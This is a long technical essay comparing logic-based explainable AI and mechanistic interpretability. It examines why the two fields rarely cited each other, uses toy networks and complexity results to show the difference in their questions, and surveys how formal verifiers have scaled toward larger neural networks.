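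A better argument for isolation is that groups working apart are less likely to share a mistake. If they read each other closely, they may settle on the same assumptions and fail together. On AXRP, Casper himself gave an example in favour of separate work: Turing machines and the lambda calculus, two definitions of computation from the 1930s that arguably taught people more together than either would have alone. But Alan Turing showed in 1936, almost as soon as both existed, that the two are equivalent, so researchers could then carry results about one over to the other. Logic-based explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability did take independent approaches, but they went years without a comparison of that kind, so neither field could benefit from the other's work.

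Casper also replied that the argument about bets supported reading more widely. The safety community was small and concentrated on a few approaches, so its members' bets were already much alike, and wider reading would have made them more varied.

Some later work went in the direction he wanted. Within months, ACDC had automated part of the search for neural circuits, and in 2025 Google DeepMind turned to practical aims, much as he had urged. Neither change brought mechanistic researchers closer to formal explanation.

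### The formal side's view of everyone else

The formal researchers also contributed to the isolation. In his 2024 survey, Marques-Silva calls logic-based explainable AI rigorous and nearly all other work in the field "non-rigorous". He also devotes a section to misconceptions he attributes to others.

The first is "the misconception of interpretability", the belief that simple models such as decision trees explain themselves. Suppose a tree for f checks x2 first, then x3, then x1. For the input (1, 1, 0) it checks that x2 is 1, x3 is 0 and x1 is 1, and outputs 1. Someone who reads that path as the explanation will cite all three values, although x1 = 1 is enough. Marques-Silva reports that such redundancy can be arbitrarily large. This is a good criticism of decision trees. The title could put off a mechanistic researcher, but the criticism doesn't apply to research into neural circuits,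 which uses the word "interpretability" too.

His classification of the subject also leaves out mechanistic work. Its two main approaches are feature attribution and feature selection, which picks out a set of input features, as Anchors and abductive explanations do. An account of what an attention head does fits neither. By his standard of rigour, a neural circuit tested only on a sample of prompts would presumably count as non-rigorous, but he doesn't discuss the case.

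Disdain seems unlikely to have kept the formal researchers from reading mechanistic work, because Marques-Silva closely reads work he disdains. He examines SHAP in enough detail to calculate its scores by hand, and he follows the attempts to repair it. He is just as critical of some claims about adversarial robustness, the study of whether small changes to an input can alter a prediction, yet he welcomes the use of that field's software to compute explanations for larger neural networks. His circle has argued with its rivals for years and borrowed from its neighbours, so its silence about mechanistic interpretability suggests that it saw the field as neither a rival nor a neighbour, or had barely heard of it.

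A solver researcher could quite plausibly have barely heard of mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science, a large database of academic publications, and found 960 works on "interpretable machine learning" for 2024 alone. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" returned 23. They explain that databases don't list blogs and forums, where much of the research appeared, and that many relevant papers don't use the term. A solver researcher who looked for related work in the usual way would have found almost nothing about neural circuits among the many papers on feature attribution.

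The tone of one survey also doesn't represent the whole field. Hadad, Katz and Bassan, who come from the same tradition of proof, treat research on neural circuits as something to build on.

### Does contact lead to citation?

The history of the NLP researchers shows that social distance can be enough to separate two groups, but not that it separated these two fields. NLP researchers complained as soon as they saw mechanistic papers, because they recognised their own methods. Marques-Silva usually points out faults in other people's work, but in his survey he never complains that anyone has reinvented abductive explanations, and as far as one can tell, nobody had. His field overlapped with mechanistic interpretability much less than NLP did, and it was the larger overlap that made the NLP separation so wasteful and so quick to repair once people met.

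If separate communities were the main cause, sharing venues and people should have led the fields to cite each other more. The timing of citations since 2024 fits this. Mechanistic papers became common at machine learning conferences in 2023, Katz's group moved towards the same conferences, and the first citations between the fields followed.

Earlier contact had no such effect. AAAI published early papers from both traditions in the same 2019 proceedings, and NeurIPS accepted work on formal explanation years before anyone in either field cited the other. The order of events since 2024 can also be read as a shared problem leading to the citations, after which people who had become interested in neural circuits submitted to the conferences where such work appears. Adolfi and colleagues, who belonged to neither community, gave formal researchers a result about neural circuits that they could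 use without meeting any mechanistic researchers.

The Jerusalem group's papers help somewhat in choosing between the readings. If contact alone had made the difference, the group should have begun to cite mechanistic work throughout its papers. Its papers on ensembles and additive models connect to that work through the result by Adolfi and colleagues, but the group drew on the mechanistic literature at length only when it set out to find neural circuits itself. A proper test would need more than one group, because it would compare formal researchers who moved to machine learning conferences with similar researchers who did not.

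Casper's views also fit the social explanation poorly. He read far more widely than most of his colleagues, and he knew the research on proving things about neural networks well enough to recommend an overview of it. He wrote in 2023 that such methods had potential but had not entered any mainstream engineering toolbox. He also doubted that interpretability would help much with verification, because tiny changes to an input so often make networks behave unexpectedly. He accused his colleagues of neglecting fields that included disentanglement, program synthesis and network compression, but he did not list formal guarantees among them.

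## The view that the fields answer different questions

Casper may have left formal guarantees off his list because they did not address what his colleagues wanted to know. Researchers compute abductive explanations to learn which inputs settle a decision, and they trace neural circuits to learn how the network gets from those inputs to the decision. If these questions are separate, neither field had much reason to cite the other.

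### Two networks with the same truth table

A network can compute f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3) in at least two ways. The AND-first network has a hidden unit h that computes x2 AND x3, and its output is 1 if x1 + h ≥ 1. The OR-first network has two hidden units, p and q, and an output y:

p = 1 if x1 + x2 ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

q = 1 if x1 + x3 ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

y = 1 if p + q ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise.

| Input | h (AND-first) | p, q (OR-first) | Output of both |
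|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

The two networks have the same abductive explanations for every input. At (1, 1, 1), for example, both have {1} and {2, 3}. It is therefore impossible to tell from the explanations alone which network they came from.

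Setting a hidden unit to 0 reveals a difference between the two networks. With h at 0, the AND-first network gets only (0, 1, 1) wrong, since x1 has its own connection to the output. With p at 0, the OR-first network outputs 0 for all eight inputs, which is wrong for five of them.

The difference can also matter when nobody interferes with the hidden units. Suppose both networks receive an input that neither was built for, with all three values at 0.6. In the AND-first network, x2 + x3 is 1.2, which is less than 2, so h stays at 0. Then x1 + h is only 0.6, and the output is 0. In the OR-first network, both sums are 1.2, which is enough to turn on p and q, and the output is 1. Anyone who read the weights could predict this disagreement. A formal researcher could also find it by allowing fractional inputs and using a solver to check whether the two networks ever differ. But recomputing the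 explanations at (1, 1, 1) would not reveal it, because they stay the same even when the inputs can take any value from 0 to 1.

Conversely, a mechanistic account of one input doesn't show which features would have been enough to produce the output. At (1, 1, 1), a trace of the AND-first network shows that x2 and x3 turned on h, and that x1 and h then turned on the output, but not that x1 alone would have been enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that such a trace is a formal proof of the network's output for that input, but they don't consider it a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. The proof also doesn't cover any other input.

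The two gaps differ, though, because the weights determine the truth table, but different weights can produce the same table. A complete account of the mechanism is therefore enough to answer the formal question, but someone still has to work out the answer. That is easy with three inputs but hard with 784 pixels, which is why the solver is needed.

### Clocks and pizzas

Trained networks also reach the same answers by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers from 0 to 58, with sums starting again from 0 after 58, as a clock starts again after 12. Neel Nanda and others had already found a network that does this by placing the numbers around a circle and adding their angles. Zhong and colleagues found the same method, which they call the Clock, in a network with ordinary attention. A network whose attention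 was fixed, so that it could not vary with the input, learned a different method, the Pizza.

A Pizza network also places the numbers around a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two numbers and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. For inputs a and b, the two methods give each possible answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

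where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Both scores are normally highest when c is the correct sum. But the extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, so the Pizza method cannot tell which pair it has, although the sums are 8 and 10.

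The networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and the errors were concentrated at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4 per cent.

An abductive explanation would not distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. If a network adds correctly, changing either number alone changes the answer, so with either algorithm, the explanation for each of the 3,481 possible pairs is that both numbers matter.

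### A function or an organisation

Formal researchers often say they are explaining a function. In *Logic for Explainable AI*, Darwiche (2023) writes that a classifier can take the form of a decision tree or a neural network but is "essentially a function". His example is a probabilistic classifier that uses three medical tests to decide whether a patient is pregnant. He says a decision graph represents the same classifier because it makes the same decision for every patient. The compiled Boolean circuit in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) is likewise meant to capture a machine learning system's input-output behaviour exactly. By this standard, the AND-first and OR-first networks are the same classifier.

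Philosophers who study mechanistic interpretability define it in a way that separates it from logic-based explainable AI. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) say that it aims to uncover a system's functional organisation: the relevant components and how they work together. They compare this to explaining an organism. They also distinguish a "holistic" explanation, which covers the whole functional structure, from a "global" one, which gives some information about the whole model. A plot of how one input feature affects the output on average is global but far from holistic. A list of every abductive explanation for every input would also be global.

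Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When people stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook argue that highlighting the label as important does not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict for other labels.

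A formal explanation would do somewhat better than highlighting. If the pixels of the label were sufficient for "phone", they would guarantee the same mistake with a pear or a shoe behind the label. But the guarantee would no longer hold if someone moved the label slightly or wrote a different word on it. The account of the neurons helps to predict what would happen in those cases, though without proof.

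Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a stricter definition with four conditions. An explanation is mechanistic if it is about the network itself rather than the larger software system around it, refers to things that really exist in the network, gives the causal steps from input to output without gaps, and makes claims that evidence could refute. An abductive explanation seems to fail only the third condition. It resembles their example of explaining that a cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms, which refers to real things but leaves out the causal steps.

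Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. The OR-first algorithm is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to the AND-first network. They write that interpretability researchers are "not primarily interested in proving theorems about neural networks". This is a very clear statement of the view that the fields answer different questions, although Jaburi himself has worked on such proofs.

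### One network, many mechanisms

These definitions assume that a network has one mechanism to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 neural circuits in it that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each could be read as a Boolean circuit in more than 500 ways consistent with its activations.

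They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms passed every interchange intervention, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the neurons. In experiments with other logic gates, every network had more than one valid reading, and larger networks had many more. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem.

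It is obvious which of the hand-built networks computes x2 AND x3, but for a network trained on f, the same tests might support both algorithms. A researcher who stopped at the first match would then miss the second.

A decision can also have multiple formal explanations, as the German credit decisions did, with dozens each. These explanations are all true at once, and a solver can list them, whereas the interpretations that Méloux and colleagues found contradict each other.

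Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the idea of a single correct explanation. They borrow the argument from philosophy of science that it would be a miracle if a theory kept making accurate new predictions without being roughly true. The XOR network weakens this argument, because many incompatible explanations of it predict perfectly under the field's usual tests. Requiring an explanation to match the activations at every layer, as explanatory faithfulness does, would rule out explanations that ignore part of the network. Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria of this kind, but doubt that preferring simpler explanations would be enough to single one out.

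In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that there is one true way to divide up a network. They note that biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules without asking which description is the true one. On their view, researchers should judge each way of dividing a network by how well it helps them understand, predict and change the network's behaviour.

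### People affected by decisions, regulators and researchers

Researchers in logic-based explainable AI usually have a particular decision in mind. Shi and colleagues mention a refused loan, a rejected application to an academic programme and a recommendation for surgery, and connect explanation with blame and legal responsibility. Marques-Silva writes for human decision-makers in high-risk settings. He also links contrastive explanations to recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different result.

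One of Darwiche's examples shows what explanation such a person might receive. A decision tree outputs yes or no based on someone's age and body mass index (BMI), and it outputs yes for a person aged 42 with a BMI of 28. His method explains that the person is at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27, or at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25. If her BMI fell below 25, the output would be no. She can use this information without knowing the order in which the tree checks her age and BMI.

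Mechanistic explanations have a different audience. Williams and colleagues distinguish explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, and place mechanistic interpretability in the second group. A refused applicant could not use a diagram of attention heads. Knowing that income and credit history decided one application does little to help a researcher who fears that a model will behave badly in untested situations.

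Both fields, however, cite regulation. Marques-Silva cites new legislation on AI as a reason for rigorous explanations, and Shi and colleagues cite the European Union's data protection law. Kästner and Crook cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to understand their capacities and limitations and to be able to intervene. They argue that these people therefore need to know how the whole system is organised.

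A certifier, who has to sign a statement about a system, may find a formal explanation easier to use. Marques-Silva wants computed explanations to be certified, so that nobody has to trust the program that produced them. A mechanistic explanation of the kind Kästner and Crook describe typically consists of diagrams and text, which another expert can criticise but a proof checker cannot verify. It might still reveal a fault that the certifier would not have thought to check for with a solver.

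### Formal researchers who looked inside

Shi and colleagues compiled their networks one neuron at a time, which formal researchers would have had no reason to do if they cared only about inputs and outputs. The first stage of their method would turn the AND-first and OR-first networks into two different Boolean circuits, each a correct description of its network's mechanism.

The second stage compiles each Boolean circuit into a diagram, which removes the difference. Two networks that compute the same function get the same diagram, as long as the researcher arranges the inputs in the same way. Shi and colleagues therefore had something close to a mechanistic explanation after the first stage, but discarded it in the second because they did not need it to answer their questions.

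They returned to the neurons once, when they traced a block of unused pixels to a unit that the output ignored. They also tried to explain their whole digit classifier by mapping the pixels that could change its answer in only one direction. Most pixels were like this, which suggested to them that the network's behaviour was still fairly simple. The map is global but not holistic, though it goes well beyond explaining one decision to one person.

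Formal researchers look for small sets of input features that are enough for a prediction, much as mechanistic researchers look for small sets of components that are enough for a behaviour. Hadad and colleagues later used this similarity to look for neural circuits with guarantees.

Williams and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt the division. They argue that studying a system's behaviour, especially its edge cases and the patterns in how it breaks down, helps researchers find mechanisms. Zhong and colleagues worked partly in this way. They found one clue to the Pizza method in the network's outputs, where the score for the correct answer depended on the difference between the two numbers. Solvers are good at finding edge cases, so a mechanistic researcher with two hypotheses about a small network could use a solver to find an input for which the hypotheses predict different outputs.

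### Why a different question doesn't explain the silence

The difference in questions largely explains why logic-based explainable AI uses solvers and mechanistic interpretability uses patching. It also explains why a researcher using formal methods could prove everything she wanted about a classifier without reading about neural circuits.

This view explains the missing citations less well, because mechanistic researchers do discuss work on which inputs matter. Olah defined his field against saliency maps, and Sharkey and colleagues mention LIME and SHAP. Kästner and Crook discuss LIME and counterfactual explanations, which show what changes to the input would have altered a decision, and argue that neither reveals how a model works as a whole. The same objection applies to abductive and contrastive explanations. The difference in questions does not by itself explain why mechanistic researchers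 discussed heuristic answers about which inputs matter but left out proved ones.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closest to an exception. In a footnote on whether simple models are easy to interpret, they cite a 2020 paper on decision trees by Yacine Izza and colleagues, who work in the formal field. But their classification of interpretability has no category that clearly fits that field's explanations. Its categories are models that are interpretable by design, mechanistic explanations, and "post-hoc" explanations, which they describe as correlating statistically with a model's behaviour. An abductive explanation is post-hoc in the sense that it is produced after training, but it is a proof, not a correlation. Marques-Silva's classification similarly leaves out neural circuits.

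The omission affects their argument. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that explanations based on behaviour must leave out some cases or describe them only coarsely, because there are too many possible inputs. Kästner and Crook reason similarly that nobody can test a complex system on every input, so researchers also need to study its mechanism. A solver covers every input in a stated set without trying them one by one, which makes proof a third option. Proof was feasible for the small networks in Shi and colleagues' experiments, but not yet for the large models that mechanistic researchers cared about, although people could run LIME and saliency maps on those models.

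## The view that proofs could not reach large models

The difference in model size may fully explain why the two fields developed apart. In 2018, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva computed explanations for networks with 10 to 20 neurons. The Circuits thread began less than two years later with a network of about 10,000 neurons, and its successors soon moved on to language models. A mechanistic interpretability researcher could reasonably ignore a method that failed on networks anywhere near the size of those she studied.

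Complexity theorists have shown that explaining a neural network is computationally hard, which suggests that faster computers and better solvers will not be enough to close the gap.

### The difficulty of explaining a prediction

Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the input. The section needs five classes:

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.
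- NP contains yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. An example is whether a formula can be made true, because the values that make it true are the proof.
- coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a proof.
- Σ₂ᵖ (pronounced "sigma two p") contains problems that ask whether there is some A for which a condition holds for every B. Researchers believe that these can be harder than anything in NP or coNP.
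- #P contains counting problems, such as how many ways there are to make a formula true.

A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Researchers widely believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves any problem complete for one of the last four classes.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló and his co-authors classified four questions about a model M whose inputs and output are 0 or 1:

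- Minimum change: given an input v and a number k, does some input that differs from v in at most k input features get a different output?
- Sufficiency check: given v and a set S of input features, does holding S at its values in v guarantee the output?
- Smallest explanation: given v and k, is there a sufficient set of at most k input features?
- Counting: given values for some of the input features, how many ways of filling in the rest make M output 1?

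| Question | Decision diagrams | Single neurons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Sufficiency check | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest explanation | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The decision diagrams here check each input feature at most once on any path, and they include decision trees.

The smallest explanation is easy to find for a single neuron that computes f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3). The neuron outputs 1 when 2x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5 is positive, and at (1, 1, 1) this sum is 2.5. Changing x1 to 0 lowers the sum by 2, and changing x2 or x3 to 0 lowers it by 1. We can free input features, letting them take either value, as long as their reductions total less than 2.5. Starting with the smallest reductions, we free x2 and x3, which leaves {1} as the explanation. In a multilayer network, the effect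 of freeing one input feature can depend on the values of the others, so this method no longer works.

The deletion algorithm for abductive explanations makes one sufficiency check per input feature, and for a multilayer network each check is coNP-complete. Finding the smallest explanation is harder still, because it requires searching over sets of features to find one that guarantees the same prediction for every input that shares those feature values with the original.

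Even small models can be hard to explain. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a smallest explanation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in NP, for networks with one hidden layer. In their work on ensembles, Bassan and colleagues studied five questions, three of which are in P for a single linear model. All five are hard when two linear models vote on the answer. However, several kinds of explanation remain easy to compute for a vote among a few decision trees.

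### The difficulty of finding a neural circuit

Mechanistic interpretability researchers face the same obstacle. Adolfi and colleagues define a neural circuit as a subset of a multilayer network's neurons. Their basic problem is to decide, given a network M, an input x and a number u, whether there is a circuit C of at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x).

This problem is NP-complete when C has to match M on one known input. If C has to match M on every possible input, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete, the same class as finding the smallest explanation of a single prediction. Running a proposed neural circuit is enough to check it on one known input, but checking it on all inputs means searching for a counterexample. Formal researchers need this search even to explain one prediction, because the explanation has to cover every input that shares the fixed values.

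Adolfi and colleagues also considered interventions. It is NP-complete to decide whether removing at most u neurons can change the output on a given input. It is also NP-complete to decide whether patching at most k neurons with their activations from another input can produce that input's output on a given list of inputs. These problems remain hard even for shallow networks. Under the usual assumptions, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a neural circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. These results are for plain multilayer networks, but language models contain such networks as their MLP blocks, so a neuron-by-neuron search there faces the same difficulty.

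One relaxed version of the problem, finding a quasi-minimal neural circuit, is in P. Such a circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change it. A simple way to find one is to delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last neuron deleted. The resulting circuit may still contain any number of neurons that don't affect the output.

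Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, the algorithm that removes connections one at a time, is suited to finding neural circuits of this kind. Because it runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the harder problems in general. They think this helps explain why the circuits it finds often contain unnecessary parts, vary with the settings and fail on inputs outside the sample.

Mechanistic researchers studied large models without formal guarantees, while formal researchers limited themselves to models small enough for proofs. Hadad and colleagues later brought guarantees to the search for neural circuits, but their method requires running a verifier. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, argues that proof is too strict a standard for this purpose.

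### Proofs that hold only nearby

Formal researchers then gave up part of the guarantee too. An abductive explanation has to hold whatever values the free input features take. A distance-restricted explanation has to hold only while each of them stays within a distance ε of its original value. In symbols, a set S is sufficient within ε if

for every input x with |xi − vi| ≤ ε for all i: if xi = vi for all i in S, then M(x) = c.

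(Other measures of distance are possible.) The explanation depends on ε, which the researcher has to choose, as the single neuron for f at (1, 1, 1) shows when fractional inputs are allowed. If ε is 0.5, the sum is at least 0.5 even when all three inputs fall as far as they can, so the explanation is the empty set. If ε is 0.7, fixing any one input is enough, which gives {1}, {2} and {3}. If ε is 1, the explanations are {1} and {2, 3}, as in the original definition.

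Existing robustness verifiers can carry out each sufficiency check, and a researcher only has to specify which pixels to hold fixed. According to *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, this raised the limit on network size from a few tens of ReLUs to several hundred.

A small ε helps because it keeps the inputs close to the original, so fewer ReLUs have a sum that could be either positive or negative. Only these undecided ReLUs complicate a proof. If the allowed inputs keep a ReLU's sum between 0.4 and 0.9, for example, the ReLU passes the sum on unchanged, and the verifier can treat the ReLU as linear. Twenty undecided ReLUs have about a million combinations of cases, and each additional one doubles the number.

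Distance-restricted explanations apply only to inputs near a given one, a limitation that Ignatiev and colleagues had criticised in LIME and Anchors, but they cover every input in that region.

### Smaller stand-ins for the network

An image with hundreds of pixels still needs many checks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) made each check faster with abstraction-refinement, which engineers have long used to verify hardware and software. The method merges neurons that behave alike to produce a much smaller network. For each class, the small network outputs a range of scores that always contains the original network's score.

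If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest for every other class, the fixed input features are sufficient for the original network too. If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, and the method takes a counterexample from the small network and runs it on the original. If the original's prediction changes as well, the input feature stays in the explanation. Otherwise the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. It starts with a tenth of the neurons and adds another tenth each time.

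Their own example, with simplified arithmetic, has three inputs and three hidden neurons. The original network predicts class 2.

| Hidden neurons merged | Input features fixed | Class 1 score | Class 2 score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 2 and 3 | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | sufficient |
| all three | 3 | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | undecided |
| two of them | 3 | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | sufficient |

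On a handwritten-digit classifier with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, this cut the average time per explanation from 208 seconds to 122. On a small network that recognised German road signs, it cut the time from six and a half hours to just under three. In both cases ε was 0.01, a very slight change if black is 0 and white is 1. In a separate test on the digits, raising ε from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation size from 59 pixels to 219.

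Heuristic explanations often failed even within these small distances. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but only 25 per cent of its explanations were sufficient on the digits, 17 per cent on the road signs and 3 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

Bassan and colleagues took their digit and photograph networks from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. They also used the competition's only language dataset, which contained medical safety queries, and needed 0.66 seconds per explanation. But the language model was tiny, and the changes they considered were to the numbers representing a sentence, not to its words.

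### 230,000 ReLUs

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) worked at a much larger scale in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. Their largest classifier had seven layers, about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters (the weights and constants learned in training). They saved time by reusing work from one check to the next and by freeing pixels in batches where possible.

The usual kind of distance-restricted explanation was still of little use at this size. For a handwritten digit, it took four hours and fixed 452 of the 784 pixels on average. The method keeps a pixel whenever the verifier fails to decide, and the verifier reached its 60-second limit on every one of these pixels without finding a counterexample. The explanation was still sufficient, but a user could not tell from it whether any particular pixel had to be included.

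De Palma and colleagues therefore changed the definition to allow for an imperfect verifier. Their version sorts the pixels into those the verifier has proved safe to free, those with a known counterexample and those it could not decide. It also lets the undecided pixels vary in later checks, which gives the search a larger space in which to find counterexamples. The search found them for 207 of the 457 pixels in the average explanation. The calculation took a little over an hour per image on average, so these averages come from only three images.

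The table compares their results with earlier ones. "Shift" is the largest change allowed to each free input feature. Where there are two times, the second is for De Palma and colleagues' new definition.

| Work | Network | Images | Shift | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues, 2018 | 10 to 20 hidden neurons | digits | any | 53 seconds |
| Bassan and colleagues | 1,400 hidden neurons | digits | 0.01 | 2 minutes |
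| Bassan and colleagues | two convolutional layers | photographs | 0.001 | 20 minutes |
| Bassan and colleagues | two convolutional layers | road signs | 0.01 | 2.8 hours |
| De Palma and colleagues | 230,000 ReLUs | digits | 0.25 | 4 hours / 1.2 hours |
| De Palma and colleagues | 230,000 ReLUs | photographs | 0.06 | 7.1 hours / 1.8 hours |

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees several pixels at once instead of testing them one after another. This is risky because two pixels can each be harmless alone but matter together. In f at (1, 1, 1), for instance, the output stays at 1 if only x1 or only x2 changes, but not if both do. The method therefore calculates a linear upper bound on how far each rival class could gain on the predicted one. Each pixel has a maximum contribution to that gain, and these contributions can simply be added up, as they could for a single neuron.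 The method then frees as many pixels as the predicted class's margin allows.

The bound is pessimistic, so some pixels may stay fixed unnecessarily. Boumazouza and colleagues also provide a way to measure how many. They produced the first explanations of this type for a ResNet, a widely used image classifier design, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They write that exact methods are intractable in that setting.

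### The distance to a language model

De Palma and colleagues applied formal explanation to a classifier with more parameters than InceptionV1, the network with which the Circuits thread began. InceptionV1 has about 7 million parameters, but it processes much larger images than their classifier does.

By size alone, even GPT-2 small seems fairly close to that classifier. It has 124 million parameters, about seven times as many. Its MLPs contain 36,864 neurons, each of which produces an activation for every token, so a 15-token sentence about Mary and John involves about 550,000 activations, a little over twice the classifier's 230,000.

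But the count leaves out the hardest parts. Attention multiplies activations by one another, and GPT-2's neurons use a smooth curve instead of ReLU's two straight pieces, so a verifier can't split each neuron into two linear cases. It is also unclear what counts as a small change to a sentence, because a word can't change gradually from "Mary" to "John" the way a pixel can darken. Researchers can allow small changes to the numbers that represent a word, as in the medical queries, but most of the resulting points don't correspond to any word.

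Recent language models are far larger. Kimi K2, Moonshot AI's open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, nearly 60,000 times as many as De Palma and colleagues' classifier. In published work on neural circuits, mechanistic methods have not reached the largest models either, but they have been applied to much larger models than the verifiers have. Yin and colleagues searched for circuits in models with up to 9 billion parameters, about 500 times the size of that classifier.

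### Marques-Silva's reply

Marques-Silva accepts the hardness proofs but objects to the conclusion people draw from them. A problem can be hard in the worst case and easy in nearly every case that comes up. His examples are SAT solvers and the simplex algorithm, which companies use for planning and scheduling. Simplex can take exponential time but hardly ever does in practice.

The best evidence for his view comes from tree models. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees that vote. Computing a single abductive explanation for one is intractable in theory, but he reports that solvers do it efficiently. He concedes that explaining medium-sized and large neural networks "has been a challenge since 2019".

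Progress since then partly supports him. If every extra ReLU had doubled the work, no one would have got from 20 neurons to 230,000 ReLUs in seven years. But much of the gain came from asking easier questions and using networks that are easier to verify. Limiting ε makes the question easier because it leaves fewer ReLUs undecided. De Palma and colleagues took their largest classifier from research on certified training, which adjusts a network's weights so that a verifier can prove it robust. Even so, the verifier ran out of time on hundreds of pixels in each image.

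Industrial SAT problems often have a structure that makes them easy to solve, and ordinary networks might likewise have one that makes them easy to explain. Adolfi and colleagues considered this possibility for neural circuits and judged that the evidence so far was against it. They did leave some room for solvers, because searching for a circuit that works on known inputs is an NP-complete problem. Researchers can therefore translate that search efficiently into a SAT problem and use the tools Marques-Silva has in mind, but they cannot expect to do this for a circuit that has to work on every input.

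Another option is to build the helpful structure into the model, as neural additive models do by treating each input feature separately. Bassan and colleagues note that finding the smallest explanation of a general network is infeasible even for toy examples. In an additive model, each feature has its own effect on the output, as in the single neuron for f. Their method ranks the features by this effect and then needs only a few checks to find the smallest explanation, about ten for a thousand features. However, an additive model cannot represent interactions between inputs, so it can't compute even XOR, and a language model has to represent much more complex interactions between the words in a sentence.

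Marques-Silva's reply therefore holds well for tree models. For neural networks, it has held mainly when researchers restricted the inputs or chose the network to suit the verifier, and nobody trains commercial language models that way.

### Small networks and the timing of citations

Scale explains why mechanistic researchers did not run solvers on language models, but it is a less convincing explanation for the small networks they also studied. The networks Zhong and colleagues trained to add two numbers have only 3,481 possible inputs, so a computer can prove a claim about every input by trying each one. The XOR network in which Méloux and colleagues found 85 neural circuits had six hidden neurons, fewer than the networks Ignatiev and colleagues had explained in 2018. Mechanistic researchers often treat such small networks as practice for larger ones, so they may have been reluctant to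 learn a method they could not use on the larger ones.

The timing also fits this view poorly. If size had been the only barrier, the two fields should have started citing each other only after proofs reached the models that mechanistic researchers cared about. Instead, they started in 2024, when formal explanation of neural networks was still mostly limited to small image classifiers. Formal researchers began to cite Adolfi and colleagues' proof that finding neural circuits is hard, so the limits on scale became one of the first subjects the two fields shared.

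## Whether the formal tools carry over to neural circuits

Hadad, Katz and Bassan applied tools from logic-based explainable AI to the search for neural circuits, with neurons in place of pixels. The verifiers work, at least on small networks, but the algorithms for finding minimal explanations transfer less well because adding a component to a circuit can make it worse.

### Agreement across a region

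ACDC accepts a neural circuit if its predictions stay close to the full model's on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues ask for agreement at every input in a region, such as all images whose pixels differ from a given image by at most 0.01. Let G(z) be the full network's output on z, and C(z) the circuit's output with every component outside it fixed at some value, such as 0. The circuit is input-robust over a region Z if

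for every z in Z: |C(z) − G(z)| ≤ δ,

where δ is a tolerance that the researcher chooses.

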